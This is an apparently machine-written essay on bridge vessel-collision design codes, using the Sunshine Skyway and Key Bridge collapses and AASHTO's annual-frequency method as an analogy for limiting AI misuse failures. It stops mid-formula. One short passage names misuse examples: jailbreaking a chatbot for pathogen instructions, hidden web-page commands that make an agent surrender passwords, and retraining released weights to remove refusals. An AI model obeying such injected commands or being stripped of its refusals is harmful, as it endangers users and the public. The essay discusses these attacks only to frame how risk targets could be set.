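# Annual Frequency Targets for AI Failures Caused by Misuse: What Bridge Collision Codes Offer

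## Annual frequency targets, design limits and two bridge collapses

A frequency target is an upper limit on the expected number of times per year that a defined failure happens. Engineers use such targets for failures they cannot rule out. American bridge codes set them for collapses caused by ships and barges. The expected number of such collapses per year for one bridge is its annual frequency of collapse, or AF. Designers of a new bridge on the national highway network have to show by calculation that its AF is no more than 0.0001 (once in 10,000 years) if the bridge is in the "critical/essential" class, or 0.001 if it is not. A strike means a vessel hitting a bridge, whether or not the bridge falls.

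Two accidents frame the history of this rule. One led to it, and the other destroyed a bridge that was older than the rule.

### The Sunshine Skyway, 1980

On the morning of May 9, 1980, a line of thunderstorms overtook the bulk carrier Summit Venture as it approached the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, Florida. In the heavy rain, the pilot lost sight of the channel and the bridge, both by eye and on radar, and the ship hit a support pier. About 1,297 feet of the bridge fell some 150 feet into the bay, along with a bus, a pickup truck and six cars, and 35 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named three causes in its report, *Ramming of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge*: the storm, the weather service's failure to warn mariners, and the pilot's failure to abandon the passage. The board added that the bridge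 had no structure around its piers to absorb or deflect a ship, and no system to warn drivers.

The bridge was in adequate repair. The state had put off replacing some rivets and bolts, but the NTSB (1981) found that this played no part in the collapse. In a letter to Florida's governor, the board explained that the pier's columns normally carried large vertical loads but little sideways load from wind. The ship's impact far exceeded the largest horizontal load in the design. One column failed, the spans above began to twist, and the rest of the collapse followed. The height of the impact mattered more than the deferred repairs, because the upper part of the bow reached the column before the lower bow reached the crashwall, a larger and stronger mass anchored in the bay bottom that might have slowed or turned the ship.

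No federal standard for protecting piers existed at the time, so each owner decided what protection to provide, if any. The NTSB (1981) pointed out to the Federal Highway Administration that France already required protection against ships on every bridge over navigable water, with reinforced piers against small vessels and artificial islands to ground large ones. The board asked for American standards. According to the NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), eleven states and the highway administration paid for a research project in 1988, and in 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the country's bridge codes, published its first guide specification for vessel collisions. Unlike the French rule, which simply required protection, the American guide included a method for calculating how often a bridge would collapse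 and a limit on that frequency.

### The Key Bridge, 2024

In the early hours of March 26, 2024, the Dali, a 984-foot container ship, was leaving Baltimore when it lost power and hit Pier 17 of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The NTSB finished its investigation in November 2025. Its final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), attributes the power loss to a single loose wire in a high-voltage switchboard. A label band shrunk onto the wire too close to its tip had kept it from going all the way into its terminal block.

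At 1:25 the wire lost contact. A breaker opened and cut the ship's low-voltage supply, which stopped the steering pumps and the pump that cooled the main engine. The engine's controls shut it down automatically when the cooling pressure dropped. The crew restored the low-voltage supply in 58 seconds, but the engine stayed off. A second blackout followed because two of the generators ran short of fuel. For months the crew had fed them through a flushing pump, which is meant for maintenance and does not restart by itself after a power cut. The pier stood only 200 feet outside the channel, and the ship hit it at about 1:29.

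A pilot's call reached police officers posted at both ends of the bridge, who stopped traffic and cleared the roadway of vehicles about 48 seconds before the strike. Nobody warned the road crew working on the span, and six of the workers died.

The board listed the loose wire as the probable cause of the strike. It said the bridge's lack of countermeasures against large ships contributed to the collapse, and that the owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, could have put them in place if it had calculated the bridge's AF. AASHTO recommended that calculation for older bridges, but no one could require it.

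The two accidents also show why a target needs a careful definition of failure. In Tampa Bay, five of the eight vehicles, carrying 32 people, drove off the broken roadway after the span had fallen. In Baltimore, the police prevented this. Each accident counts as one collapse in an AF, although the Tampa Bay collapse killed 35 people and the Baltimore collapse killed six. The target limits only how often bridges collapse, so other measures, such as warning lights and gates, are needed to limit the harm from each collapse.

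### Design envelopes and three kinds of failure

A design envelope is the range of loads, uses and conditions that a system's designers planned for. The Sunshine Skyway's piers were designed to carry a great deal of weight and withstand some wind, but not anything like the impact of a 600-foot ship.

The Key Bridge is a less clear-cut case. Its engineers worked to a 1969 code that did not mention ship strikes, but they gave the bridge some protection, using criteria specific to the project. They set four dolphins (round structures in the water that can stop or deflect a ship) near the main piers and put crushable fenders around the piers. The fenders protected a pier once, when the Blue Nagoya, a 390-foot container ship with about a tenth of the Dali's displacement, lost its steering and hit Pier 17 in either 1977 or 1980 (the board's two reports disagree on the year). The fender was a total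 loss, but the pier had only minor surface damage. The Dali passed the dolphins without touching them and was far too heavy for the pier to withstand.

In March 2006, according to minutes quoted by the NTSB, a representative of the Key Bridge's owner told a harbor safety committee that the bridge could not be expected to withstand a collision with a large vessel, because its designers had not planned for one. Inspectors found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and again in 2023, with its pier protection in place and working. The warning and the inspection findings were both correct, because routine inspections check for deterioration, and a bridge can be in good condition for the ships of 1977 while the ships in the channel grow to several times that size.

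Failures differ in where the load comes from, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

A system can fail under the loads its designers planned for. In 1983 a 100-foot section of the Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut fell under ordinary highway traffic, and three motorists died. The fault in such cases is in the structure or its upkeep, and the remedy is better design, materials or inspection.

A bridge can also fail under an accidental load from outside, as the Sunshine Skyway and the Key Bridge both did when ships hit their piers. The AF target covers this case. It requires designers to account for ship strikes, but not to make a bridge that survives every conceivable one.

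Finally, someone can set out to make the system fail. A failure counts as intentional only if someone meant to cause it, so one caused by carelessness, however gross, is still an accident. The Dali's collision would therefore count as an accident even if a jury accepted every allegation in the criminal case, because no one was trying to hit the bridge. The Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, from May 2026, describes charges that two companies operating the ship, and one of their employees, relied on the wrong fuel pump, knowingly failed to report the hazard and later lied to investigators. Prosecutors allege that with the proper pumps the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge. The companies pleaded not guilty, as WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026) reported in July, and AP (2026) gives October 2027 as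 the trial date.

The distinction matters because accidents leave statistics that an engineer can use. The NTSB counted 328 strikes on American bridges by large ocean-going vessels from 2002 through 2023, about 15 a year. The reports cite misjudged clearances in 77 of them, maneuvering problems in 69, currents in 23, wind in 20 and loss of power or propulsion in 15, while 79 give no cause. Deliberate ramming is not a listed category. This record is a fair guide to next year as long as traffic and ships do not change much, because thunderstorms and loose wires occur regardless of the bridge's defenses or the size of the passing ship. A person who wanted the bridge down would study its defenses, wait for the largest ship, and aim for another pier if the owner fortified Pier 17. The formula for the AF starts from the number of passing ships and the chance that one strays off course, and it has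 no term for a captain who steers at the pier on purpose.

### Frequency and probability

The NTSB describes the AF as the probability that a bridge collapses in a year. Strictly, it is a frequency, the expected number of collapses per year, which is almost equal to the probability when both are small.

Let λ (lambda) be the expected number of failures per year, and suppose that failures arrive independently of one another and at a steady rate. Cut the year into n short slices, so that each slice has a chance of λ/n of containing a failure. The chance that all n slices pass without one is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one failure in the year is whatever remains:

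P = 1 − e^(−λ)

For the stricter bridge target, λ = 0.0001, and P = 1 − e^(−0.0001) = 0.000099995. The frequency overstates the probability by one part in 20,000, far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, so bridge engineers can use the two words interchangeably. For an event expected once every two years, λ = 0.5, and P = 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. The chance of at least one event in a year is therefore 39%, not the 50% you would get by reading the frequency as a probability. The two differ because every event in a year adds to the expected count, but a year with several events counts only once towards the probability. The relative error is about half of λ, so it reaches 5% at 0.1 a year. Above one a year, the frequency can't be read as a probability at all, because a probability can't exceed 1. A failure expected three times a year has a 95% chance of happening at least once in a year.

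This matters little for bridges, because a collapsed bridge cannot collapse again until it is rebuilt. It matters more for a system that can fail again the next day. The assumption that failures are independent also may not hold when people cause them, because one person's success can teach others the method. Failures then cluster, so the same yearly average includes more years with few or no failures and some years with very many.

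### What a collapse or a quiet decade can prove

A target above zero permits some failures. A bridge with an AF of exactly 0.0001 has about a 1% chance of being brought down by a ship within a century. If it does fall, the designers may have met the target and been unlucky. The NTSB says that collapse is possible when the AF is below the threshold and not certain when it is above. When the NTSB (2025) urged the owners of 68 older bridges to calculate their AFs, it added that it was not predicting that those bridges would collapse.

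A record without collapses is even weaker evidence. A bridge at 30 times the stricter limit, or 0.003 collapses a year, has a chance of e^(−0.03), or 97%, of getting through any ten years without one. The board's calculation placed the Key Bridge at roughly this level. A bridge that exactly meets the limit has a 99.9% chance, so ten years without a collapse would barely help distinguish the two. Even over 47 years, the age of the Key Bridge when it fell, the worse bridge would have about an 87% chance of surviving at that constant rate.

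Suppose, however, that an observer does not know which of these two bridges they are looking at. Ten years without a collapse shift the odds toward the better bridge by a factor of only about 1.03, while a collapse in any given year shifts them toward the worse one by a factor of about 30. A collapse is therefore good reason to suspect, but not proof, that a bridge missed its target, and the absence of one is almost no reason to think that the bridge met it. This is why engineers check the target by calculation, from traffic, geometry and the strength of piers, rather than waiting to see whether a single bridge collapses.

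### Misuse of AI systems

Misuse means that an outside person uses or attacks an AI system against its developer's intent. Someone might get a chatbot to give instructions for making a pathogen despite its training to refuse. A criminal might use a coding model to break into a company's network, or hide commands in a web page so that an AI agent reading it hands over its user's passwords. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a person can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. A misuse failure is the defined harmful event that results, such as a break-in or a poisoning. The term excludes failures in intended use, the equivalent of a bridge's planned load, such as a chatbot giving an honest user the wrong dose of a medicine. It also excludes damage that a model does without any outside person wanting it to.

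Misuse is therefore comparable to deliberately steering a ship into a pier, which the bridge code does not cover. For accidental strikes, engineers have a defined failure, a limit on its annual frequency and an accepted way to calculate whether a design stays under that limit. The question is whether a deployed AI system could have the same three things for failures that people are trying to cause and, if not, which part of the bridge method fails.

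## How the bridge code calculates the yearly chance of collapse

To calculate a bridge's AF, engineers split a collapse into steps for which they have at least some evidence: a ship passes, it goes off course, it reaches a pier rather than open water, and it hits hard enough to bring the pier down. AASHTO's name for this procedure is Method II. (Its guide also has a simpler Method I, mainly for shallow waterways that carry barges, and a cost-benefit procedure, Method III.) In a slide presentation for bridge owners, FHWA's *NTSB Francis Scott Key Bridge Investigation Urgent Recommendations*, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) writes Method II as a product of five factors:

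AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of vessels that pass the bridge in a year. PA, the probability of aberrancy, is the chance that a passing vessel strays from its path. PG, the geometric probability, is the chance that a stray vessel hits a particular pier. PC is the chance that the pier collapses once a vessel has hit it. PF lowers the result if something shields the pier. N is a number per year and the other four are fractions between 0 and 1, so their product is a number of collapses per year.

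### Counting the ships

Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity, position, speed, heading and dimensions. Federal agencies archive these broadcasts, and engineers take N from the archives.

In *There's No Such Thing as Free Shipping* (2026), Jimenez, Chakroborty and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University counted ship passages at bridges across the country. They drew each bridge as a line on a map, joined each ship's successive positions with straight segments, and counted a passage wherever a segment crossed the line. Some ships seemed to jump hundreds of miles between broadcasts, so the team ignored any broadcast that implied a speed above 25 knots. They also dropped crossings slower than half a knot, because a ship parked under a bridge keeps broadcasting and inflates the count. They excluded a weaker class of transponder,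 including one on a sailboat that reported a length of nearly a kilometer. The NTSB warned that some of its own traffic counts may be too high, because a ship can transmit several times as it passes and the board had not removed all the duplicates.

The lack of weight data is a more awkward gap, because the force of a collision depends on how heavy the ship is. AIS does not report deadweight tonnage (the weight a ship can carry) or displacement. FHWA refers engineers to Coast Guard records and commercial databases, some of which they have to search ship by ship. Jimenez and colleagues used ship length as a stand-in for weight.

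Traffic also changes from year to year. In an FHWA example for one unnamed waterway, 593 ships passed in 2019, 439 in 2020 and 873 in 2023. Since AF is proportional to N, a bridge there would have had about twice the AF in 2023 that it had in 2020, if the bridge and the mix of ships stayed the same. Even so, N is the best-measured of the five factors, because ships can be counted.

### Ships that go off course

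PA is itself a product, of a base rate and four corrections:

PA = BR × RB × RC × RXC × RD

The base rate, BR, is 0.6 in 10,000 passages for ships, or about one in 16,700, and 1.2 in 10,000 for barges. Engineers who have a waterway's own accident records can use those instead of these figures.

RB corrects for bends. It is 1 on a straight channel, 1 + θ/45 if the bridge stands in a turn of θ degrees, and 1 + θ/90 if it stands just before or after one. The corrections for currents are RC = 1 + V/10 for a current of V knots along the ship's path, and RXC = 1 + V for one across it. A one-knot current from the side therefore doubles PA, while the same current from ahead or astern adds only 10%. RD corrects for traffic density, and the engineer picks 1.0, 1.3 or 1.6 for low, average or high density. No correction can be less than 1, so they never lower the estimate.

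They can raise it a good deal. *Determination of Barge Impact Probabilities for Bridge Design* (Consolazio and Kantrales, 2016) calculates all four for ten Florida bridges. Their product ranges from about 1.3 at the Gandy Bridge in Tampa to 5.7 at the Highway 90 bridge over the Escambia River, which is near a bend and has a strong cross-current.

The base rate comes from old counts that mix different kinds of accidents. According to Consolazio and Kantrales, the code's drafters had only a small collection of accident statistics from before 1991, which included groundings and collisions between vessels because records of bridge strikes were scarce. Pilots have since gained satellite positioning, AIS and electronic charts, and training requirements for tug operators have become stricter. The old figures are hard to replace. The Coast Guard told the Florida researchers that it could not feasibly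 supply nationwide collision records. Jimenez and colleagues cited that difficulty when they used the standard base rate instead, and they set all four corrections to 1.

The code also applies a single rate to all ships, so it assigned the Dali, which had a flushing pump feeding two of its generators, the same chance of going off course as the best-maintained ship in the port.

### Where a stray ship ends up

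For PG, the code treats the position of a stray ship, as it reaches the line of the bridge, as a random draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The curve is centered on the ship's intended path, and its standard deviation equals the length of the ship. A ship hits the pier if any part of its width overlaps any part of the pier's width, so PG is the area under the curve over a strip as wide as the two together. If x is the distance from the path to the center of the pier, w the width of the strip, L the ship's length and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

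PG = Φ((x + w/2)/L) − Φ((x − w/2)/L)

Engineers leave out piers more than three ship lengths from the path, where very little of the curve remains.

Consolazio and Kantrales trace the curve's bell shape and its standard deviation of one ship length to historical records of ships hitting bridges, not to a physical law. Engineers use the same curve for barges. The formula does not include the width of the waterway, so on a narrow river part of the curve lies over dry land. The Florida values of PG, summed over all the piers of a bridge, ranged from 0.16 to 0.96, depending on the bridge and the assumed size of the barge tow. At 0.96, nearly every stray barge would hit a pier. Consolazio and Kantrales recommended more research on PG, particularly for narrow waterways.

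The Eurocode, Europe's set of structural standards, has a formula that follows the mechanics of an accident more closely. It includes a failure rate per kilometer traveled and a separate chance that the crew avoids the collision. Consolazio and Kantrales point out that the Eurocode gives no values for either. The American method is cruder, but engineers can put numbers into it.

The bell curve describes ships that drift. If someone steered a ship at a pier, PG would be close to 1 wherever the pier stood.

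### Whether the pier falls

PC depends on a ratio, H/P. H is the largest sideways load that the pier can bear, which engineers calculate from its structure and foundations. P is the force of the collision. For ships the code estimates it as

P = 220 × √DWT × V/27

with P in kips (thousands of pounds), DWT the deadweight tonnage in metric tons and V the speed in feet per second. A ship of 116,000 tons, about the Dali's size, moving at 10 feet per second (6 knots) would hit with a force of about 28,000 kips. Doubling the speed doubles the force, but it takes four times the tonnage to do the same.

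The chance of collapse then follows from three formulas:

- If H/P is below 0.1, PC = 0.1 + 9 × (0.1 − H/P).
- If H/P is between 0.1 and 1, PC = 0.111 × (1 − H/P).
- If H/P is 1 or more, PC = 0.

The resulting line has a sharp bend in it. The chance of collapse drops from 100% for a pier with no strength to 10% for a pier with a tenth of the strength needed to resist the force. This means that, under the code, a pier hit with ten times the force it can bear has a 90% chance of standing. As the pier's strength increases further, the chance of collapse declines slowly to zero.

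The reason is that the drafters had few data on ships hitting bridges when they wrote the formula. *Validation and Implementation of Bridge Design Specifications for Barge Impact Loading* (Consolazio, Getter and Kantrales, 2014) explains that they relied on a historical analysis of ships hitting other ships. Some leniency is reasonable, because many strikes are glancing blows that deliver much less than the full force. But engineers can't use the damage one hull does to another to work out how a concrete pier responds when a vessel hits it.

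### Protection, and adding up

PF runs from 1 for an exposed pier to 0 for one that no ship can reach. It equals 1 minus the share of approaches blocked by an obstacle, such as a dolphin, an island or shallow water.

For dolphins, the code uses another bell curve, over the ship's angle of approach, centered on a ship coming straight at the pier and with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. The protection is the area under the curve for the angles at which the ship would hit the dolphin first. The Key Bridge's dolphins were 28 feet across and 489 feet from the piers. As a rough illustration, a dolphin of that size and at that distance, directly in front of a pier, would cover about 11 degrees on each side against a ship 48 meters wide, which gives about 28% protection and a PF of 0.72. This calculation covers only geometry. FHWA also lists the dolphin's ability to absorb the ship's energy,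 and a dolphin from the 1970s might do little against a ship of the Dali's size.

Much of this calculation depends on the engineer's judgment, and those choices can change the result a lot. An artificial island around a pier makes a collapse less likely, but it is also a bigger target for ships. For the Fred Hartman Bridge in Texas, Jimenez and colleagues estimated one strike in 40 years if only hits on the pier itself count, and one in 15 years if hits on the structures attached to it count too.

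Finally, the engineer repeats the calculation for every pier, both directions of travel and every class of ship, and adds up the results. With four piers, two directions and ten classes, there are 80 products to add. The spans can also count as targets if ships are tall enough to hit them. The engineer can add the results because they are expected numbers, which, unlike probabilities, always add, even when the events are related.

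For a new bridge, engineers use the calculation to choose a "design vessel". The piers must withstand that vessel and anything smaller, and the combined AF from all larger ships must not exceed the limit. For an existing bridge, the calculation includes ships of every size.

### One pier worked through

The illustrative inputs below roughly resemble the situation of Pier 17 of the Key Bridge, but only the traffic figure comes from the NTSB. Suppose that 1,873 ships a year, each 300 meters long, pass the pier on a straight channel with no current and little other traffic. The center of the pier is 183 meters from their path, and the combined width of the pier and a ship is 60 meters. The pier has a tenth of the strength it would need to resist the force of a collision (H/P = 0.1), and nothing protects it.

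The number of ships that go off course each year is

N × PA = 1,873 × 0.00006 = 0.112

or about one every nine years. The strip in which a ship would hit the pier runs from 153 to 213 meters from the path, which is 0.51 to 0.71 ship lengths. The area under the bell curve between those two points is

PG = Φ(0.71) − Φ(0.51) = 0.761 − 0.695 = 0.066

With H/P at 0.1, PC is 0.1, and with no protection PF is 1. So

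AF = 0.112 × 0.066 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.00074

This is one collapse in about 1,350 years, from one pier and one direction of travel.

The NTSB obtained 0.000743 for Pier 17 and outbound ships, the same traffic as in the example. The match is partly luck, because the board worked with a fleet of different ships and a pier that had dolphins in front of it. With the PF of 0.72 from the rough illustration above, the example would give only 0.00053. Still, the example shows that ordinary inputs produce a figure about the size of the board's.

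If we change one input at a time, ship length makes little difference, because PG stays between 0.066 and 0.08 for any length between 150 and 300 meters. Moving the pier twice as far from the path cuts AF by a little over 40%. Because of the bend in the formula, weakening the pier changes AF far more than strengthening it does. Halving the pier's strength multiplies AF by 5.5, to 0.0041, while making it five times stronger cuts AF by less than half, to 0.00041. To bring this pier below the stricter limit of 0.0001 by strength alone, the owner would have to raise H/P from 0.1 to about 0.88, which helps explain why owners of old bridges think first of islands and dolphins.

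### The Key Bridge's figures

After the collapse, the NTSB used recent traffic data to carry out its vulnerability assessment, which is a Method II calculation for a particular bridge. In 2023, 1,902 ocean-going ships passed under the main span inbound and 1,873 outbound. The board added up the AFs of the four piers supporting the part of the bridge over the channel. The table gives its results as expected collapses per million years, so the stricter limit of 0.0001 a year is 100 on this scale.

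| Pier | Inbound ships | Outbound ships | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 17 | 687 | 743 | 1,430 |
| 18 | 693 | 749 | 1,442 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 1,405 | 1,516 | 2,921 |

The total AF of 0.002921 means about one collapse in 342 years, or one in 1.3 million passages. Piers 17 and 18, on either side of the channel, account for 98% of it. The Dali hit Pier 17, but by this calculation a collapse from a strike on Pier 18 was just as likely. Pier 16 alone had an AF of almost half the 0.0001 that the code allows for the whole structure, so the rest of the bridge didn't have a wide safety margin either.

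Outbound ships contributed more to the risk than inbound ones, although there were slightly fewer of them. The risk per passage was about 10% higher for outbound ships, which could be due to speed, loading or the position of the dolphins.

The board blamed the limited protection from the dolphins and the piers themselves, which were too weak for modern ships and so close to the channel that a stray ship had little time to correct its path. Traffic restrictions alone could not have solved the problem, because with the same mix of ships, the port would have had to cut its passages from 3,775 a year to about 130 to bring the bridge within the limit.

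How much to trust the total depends on the evidence for each factor. N is a direct count. The base rate and the spread of the bell curve come from counts of accidents before 1991. The corrections for bends and currents use measured inputs, while the engineer judges traffic density and much of PF. H comes from structural analysis, and the conversion of H/P into a chance of collapse is based on a different kind of accident. Researchers have since tested the two factors that looked most doubtful, the base rate and PC.

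### Testing the base rate

To test the barge rate, Consolazio and Kantrales ran the formula backwards. They divided the number of barge strikes at a bridge by the number of barge passages to get the chance of a strike per passage. Then they divided that by PG, PF and the four corrections to get the base rate.

They had 25 strikes at 13 Florida bridges, from 2000 or 2002 up to 2014. The traffic figures took more than six months to obtain and covered roughly every other year, so the researchers filled the gaps with fitted curves. They also had to adjust for tugs that had gone unreported. Their answer depends heavily on which bridges they include:

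| Bridges included | Base rate per 10,000 passages | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 5.2 | 3.6 to 7.6 |
| 11 (two with little traffic left out) | 1.5 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| 9 in the Florida panhandle | 1.1 | 0.75 to 1.6 |
| 8 in the panhandle, without the Dupont Bridge | 0.54 | 0.40 to 0.71 |
| Code value, for comparison | 1.2 | |

Consolazio and Kantrales recommended a rate of 0.54, which is 55% below the code's value. If all 13 bridges were included, the same data would give a rate more than four times the code's value.

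The study left out five bridges because few barges passed under them. I think this was reasonable, because at the Atlantic Boulevard Bridge in Jacksonville, a single strike in about 320 outbound passages produced a very high rate.

Most of the bridges were in the study because barges had hit them before. Choosing bridges this way makes those with little barge traffic look more dangerous than they are, and a simple average gives them as much weight as busy ones. The recommended figure rests on only 17 strikes, eight of them at the Bob Sikes Bridge near Pensacola. Three of the eight bridges had no recorded strikes, and without them the average would be about 0.86, still below the code's value. The confidence intervals do not account for how the bridges were chosen or averaged. The barge rate has probably fallen since 1991, but 25 strikes are too few to show by how much.

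The study covered barges only, and the ship rate in the code is still 0.6 in 10,000. If the true ship rate were also 55% below the code's, the Key Bridge's AF would drop from 0.0029 to 0.0013, or from 29 times the stricter limit to 13 times.

The Johns Hopkins estimate is a partial check for ships. Jimenez and colleagues left out PC and calculated only how often ships at least 150 meters long would hit the Key Bridge. They got 0.0305 strikes a year, or one in 33 years, for the four piers nearest the channel. Including every pier raises the rate by 14.66%, to about one in 29 years. The strike rate in the worked example above, applied to both main piers and both directions of travel, comes to 0.030 a year, close to their four-pier figure. But these figures share the code's base rate and bell curve, so their agreement confirms the traffic count and the arithmetic and is little evidence of whether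 ships really stray 0.6 times in 10,000.

The Key Bridge's own history is independent evidence, though there is very little of it. Ships hit Pier 17 twice in 47 years, and one of them, the Blue Nagoya, was too short to count in the Johns Hopkins estimate. At 0.0305 a year, the expected number of strikes by large ships over that time is 1.4, and there was one. One strike is consistent with that rate, but also with a true rate half or twice as high. The test is also biased, since people examine this bridge's record because it fell.

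### Testing the chance of collapse

Work on PC has changed the results much more, and in the opposite direction. In 2004, University of Florida researchers rammed a full-sized barge into piers of an old causeway at St. George Island before it was demolished. They found that the code's method underestimates the forces inside a pier because it treats the collision as a steady push. In a real impact, the heavy roadway on top first holds the pier back and then, once moving, pulls it further over. In later simulations of bridges around Florida, this effect typically raised the bending forces in the columns by 50% to 100%.

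The group then replaced the formula for PC. As Consolazio and colleagues describe, they simulated thousands of barge impacts on ten different bridges, varying the loads and the strength of the structures, and fitted a curve to the upper edge of the results:

PC = 0.00000233 × e^(13 × D/C), up to a maximum of 1

D/C is the demand on the structure divided by its capacity, roughly the inverse of H/P. On the Florida curve, the chance of collapse is about 0.15% at a D/C of 0.5, 8% at 0.8, and 100% at 1. The code's formula gives a chance of zero when the force just equals the pier's strength. The Florida curve is deliberately cautious, but that explains only a small part of this difference.

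Consolazio and colleagues applied their methods to two recently built bridges designed under the 1991 rules. Consolazio and Kantrales later listed the results and recalculated them with the lower barge rate.

| Bridge | Code's method | Florida methods | Florida methods with the lower barge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant Grady Patton Bridge, Florida | once in 1,460,000 years | once in 1,448 years | once in 3,226 years |
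| LA-1 Bridge, Louisiana | once in 18,060 years | once in 7.3 years | once in 15.9 years |

AASHTO's 2009 guide used the LA-1 Bridge as its example to demonstrate Method II. For the same bridge and the same barges, the two sets of methods give results that differ by a factor of about 2,500. The new formula for PC is not the only cause, because the Florida methods also include dynamic effects and a different force model, which gives greater forces on flat-faced piers such as these. Consolazio and colleagues suspected that the code's strike factors were too high and might account for some of the excess, which led to the barge study. The lower rate removed a little over half of the excess. A few decades of service can test a prediction of once in 7.3 or 15.9 years, unlike a prediction of once in 10,000 years.

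The Florida curve is based on barges, and engineers still use the code's formula for ships. Jimenez and colleagues estimated that the NTSB's assessment of the Key Bridge implies about a 10% chance of collapse per strike. They also wrote that there was little doubt a direct hit from a ship like the Dali would bring down an unprotected bridge of that kind. The share of strikes that are direct is unknown. At their rate of 0.0305 strikes a year, a 10% chance of collapse per strike gives one collapse in about 330 years, close to the NTSB's result, while a 50% chance gives one in 66 years.

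## How the acceptable frequency is chosen and what it adds up to

An owner can learn from an AF how often to expect a collapse, but not whether that is too often. *Vessel Collision Design of Bridges* (Knott and Prucz, 2000) explains that designers have to accept some risk because a bridge built for the worst conceivable strike could cost more than it is worth. American codes allow 0.0001 collapses a year for critical/essential bridges and 0.001 for typical ones.

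### Who decides which limit applies

The bridge's owner assigns the class. AASHTO's *Guide Specification and Commentary for Vessel Collision Design of Highway Bridges* (1991) called the two classes "critical" and "regular". Under its tests, a bridge is critical if police, fire crews and health services would need it in an emergency on the other side of the water, or if it is an important link in the highway network that the military relies on. FHWA also lists heavy traffic, a lack of detours and a large economic loss from closure as considerations.

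The commentary illustrates the first test with the Tasman Bridge in Hobart, Australia, which a ship brought down in 1975. The bridge stayed closed for 33 months, and the nearest other crossing was 30 miles away. Investigators found more suicide, divorce, bankruptcy, crime and illness in the suburb that had lost its link to the city's hospitals and police.

AASHTO describes the classification as "necessarily subjective". The criteria include routes to schools and arenas, so most busy city bridges could qualify. They give no traffic count or detour length to settle borderline cases. The classification changes the limit by a factor of ten, and the owner who chooses it also pays for the stronger piers.

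### Where the two numbers came from

Code writers commonly justify a limit like this in one of three ways. They compare the risk with others that people already live with, cap the danger to any one person or to society, or weigh the cost of more safety against the losses it would prevent. AASHTO used risk comparison for Method II and cost-benefit analysis for Method III.

The reasoning behind the Method II limits is thin. The guide's consultants searched the literature, spoke to risk experts and reproduced two charts, one of deaths from natural events and one of failures in engineering projects. They then based the limits on these comparisons "and their judgment". On the engineering chart, 0.0001 a year matches the failure rate of dams, while 0.001 matches that of fixed drilling rigs and is higher than that of foundations. The engineering firm Modjeski and Masters had already recommended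 the stricter limit for Louisiana's waterways, and it had been used for several long bridges, including the Annacis Island Bridge near Vancouver.

The charts show actual failure rates for dams and rigs, not rates that anyone has agreed to accept. The commentary does not explain why bridges and dams should be equally safe. The guide also gives little reason for the limit in its simpler Method I, which caps the share of passing ships that may be larger than the one the piers can withstand. The limit is based on Scandinavian rules that allowed 10% or 20%, depending on how hard the water was to navigate. The guide treats these values as too high and halves them without further explanation.

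The authors called the acceptance criteria one of the hardest parts of the guide, wrote that defining acceptable risk is inherently subjective, and expected the method to change as society learned more about setting such limits. They also wanted a rule that bridge designers could easily use, and two round numbers provided one.

According to Knott and Prucz, other codes and bridge projects generally use values in the same range, from 0.001 to 0.0001. They add that each value usually belongs to a particular method of calculation and that engineers should use it with that method. For the LA-1 Bridge in Louisiana, for example, the Florida methods give a far higher AF than the code's method. If AASHTO adopted the Florida methods but kept its limits, the bridge would go from well within the stricter limit to more than a thousand times over it, although the actual danger would not have changed.

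The limits are the same today as in 1991, but AASHTO may revise them. Jason Hastings, vice chair of its bridge committee, told SmartBrief in *ACI Convention Recap Part 3* that the committee was already reviewing the vessel-collision criteria when the Key Bridge fell.

### Risk to a person and risk to society

Neither AASHTO limit sets a maximum risk to people on the bridge. The guide accounts for deaths only indirectly, for example by making heavy traffic a reason to classify a bridge as critical.

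Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation bases its targets on the risk to people and uses two levels instead of one. For a member of the public, it treats a yearly chance of death from accidents at a nuclear site as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The regulator also sets two levels for the risk to society as a whole, which are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million a year for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

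As a rough illustration, we can apply the levels for individuals to a bridge. Suppose that a commuter crosses twice a day, 250 days a year, and each crossing takes two minutes. The commuter is on the bridge for 1,000 minutes a year, or 0.19% of the time. If the bridge has an AF of 0.0001 and everyone on it dies when it falls, the commuter's yearly risk is

0.0001 × 0.0019 = 0.00000019

or about one in 5 million, which is broadly acceptable by the British standard. With the Key Bridge's AF of 0.0029, the risk is one in 180,000, which falls between the two levels. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because drivers can also go over the broken edge after a collapse, as they did in Tampa Bay.

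A maintenance worker who spends 200 eight-hour shifts a year on the bridge is there 18% of the time. At the Key Bridge's AF, this worker's risk is one in 1,900 a year, about five times the level the British regulator treats as unacceptable for the public. The six people who died in Baltimore were members of a road crew. A limit on individual risk would therefore have drawn attention to bridge workers, whereas a limit on collapses does not distinguish them from anyone else.

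### Cost against benefit

Method III is for cases where the Method II limit would be unreasonably expensive to meet, such as old bridges or very wide waterways with many exposed piers. The owner first has to know the AF, and then compares the cost of protection with the losses it would prevent. If protection costs more, the owner can justify leaving the bridge above the limit.

The losses from a collapse make up the disruption cost, DC:

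DC = pier replacement + span replacement + motorist inconvenience + port interruption

AASHTO normally leaves out deaths, along with environmental and business losses, because they are hard to estimate. FHWA now includes casualties.

Since these losses lie in the future, the owner discounts them to a present value:

PW = AF × DA / (AF + i − g)

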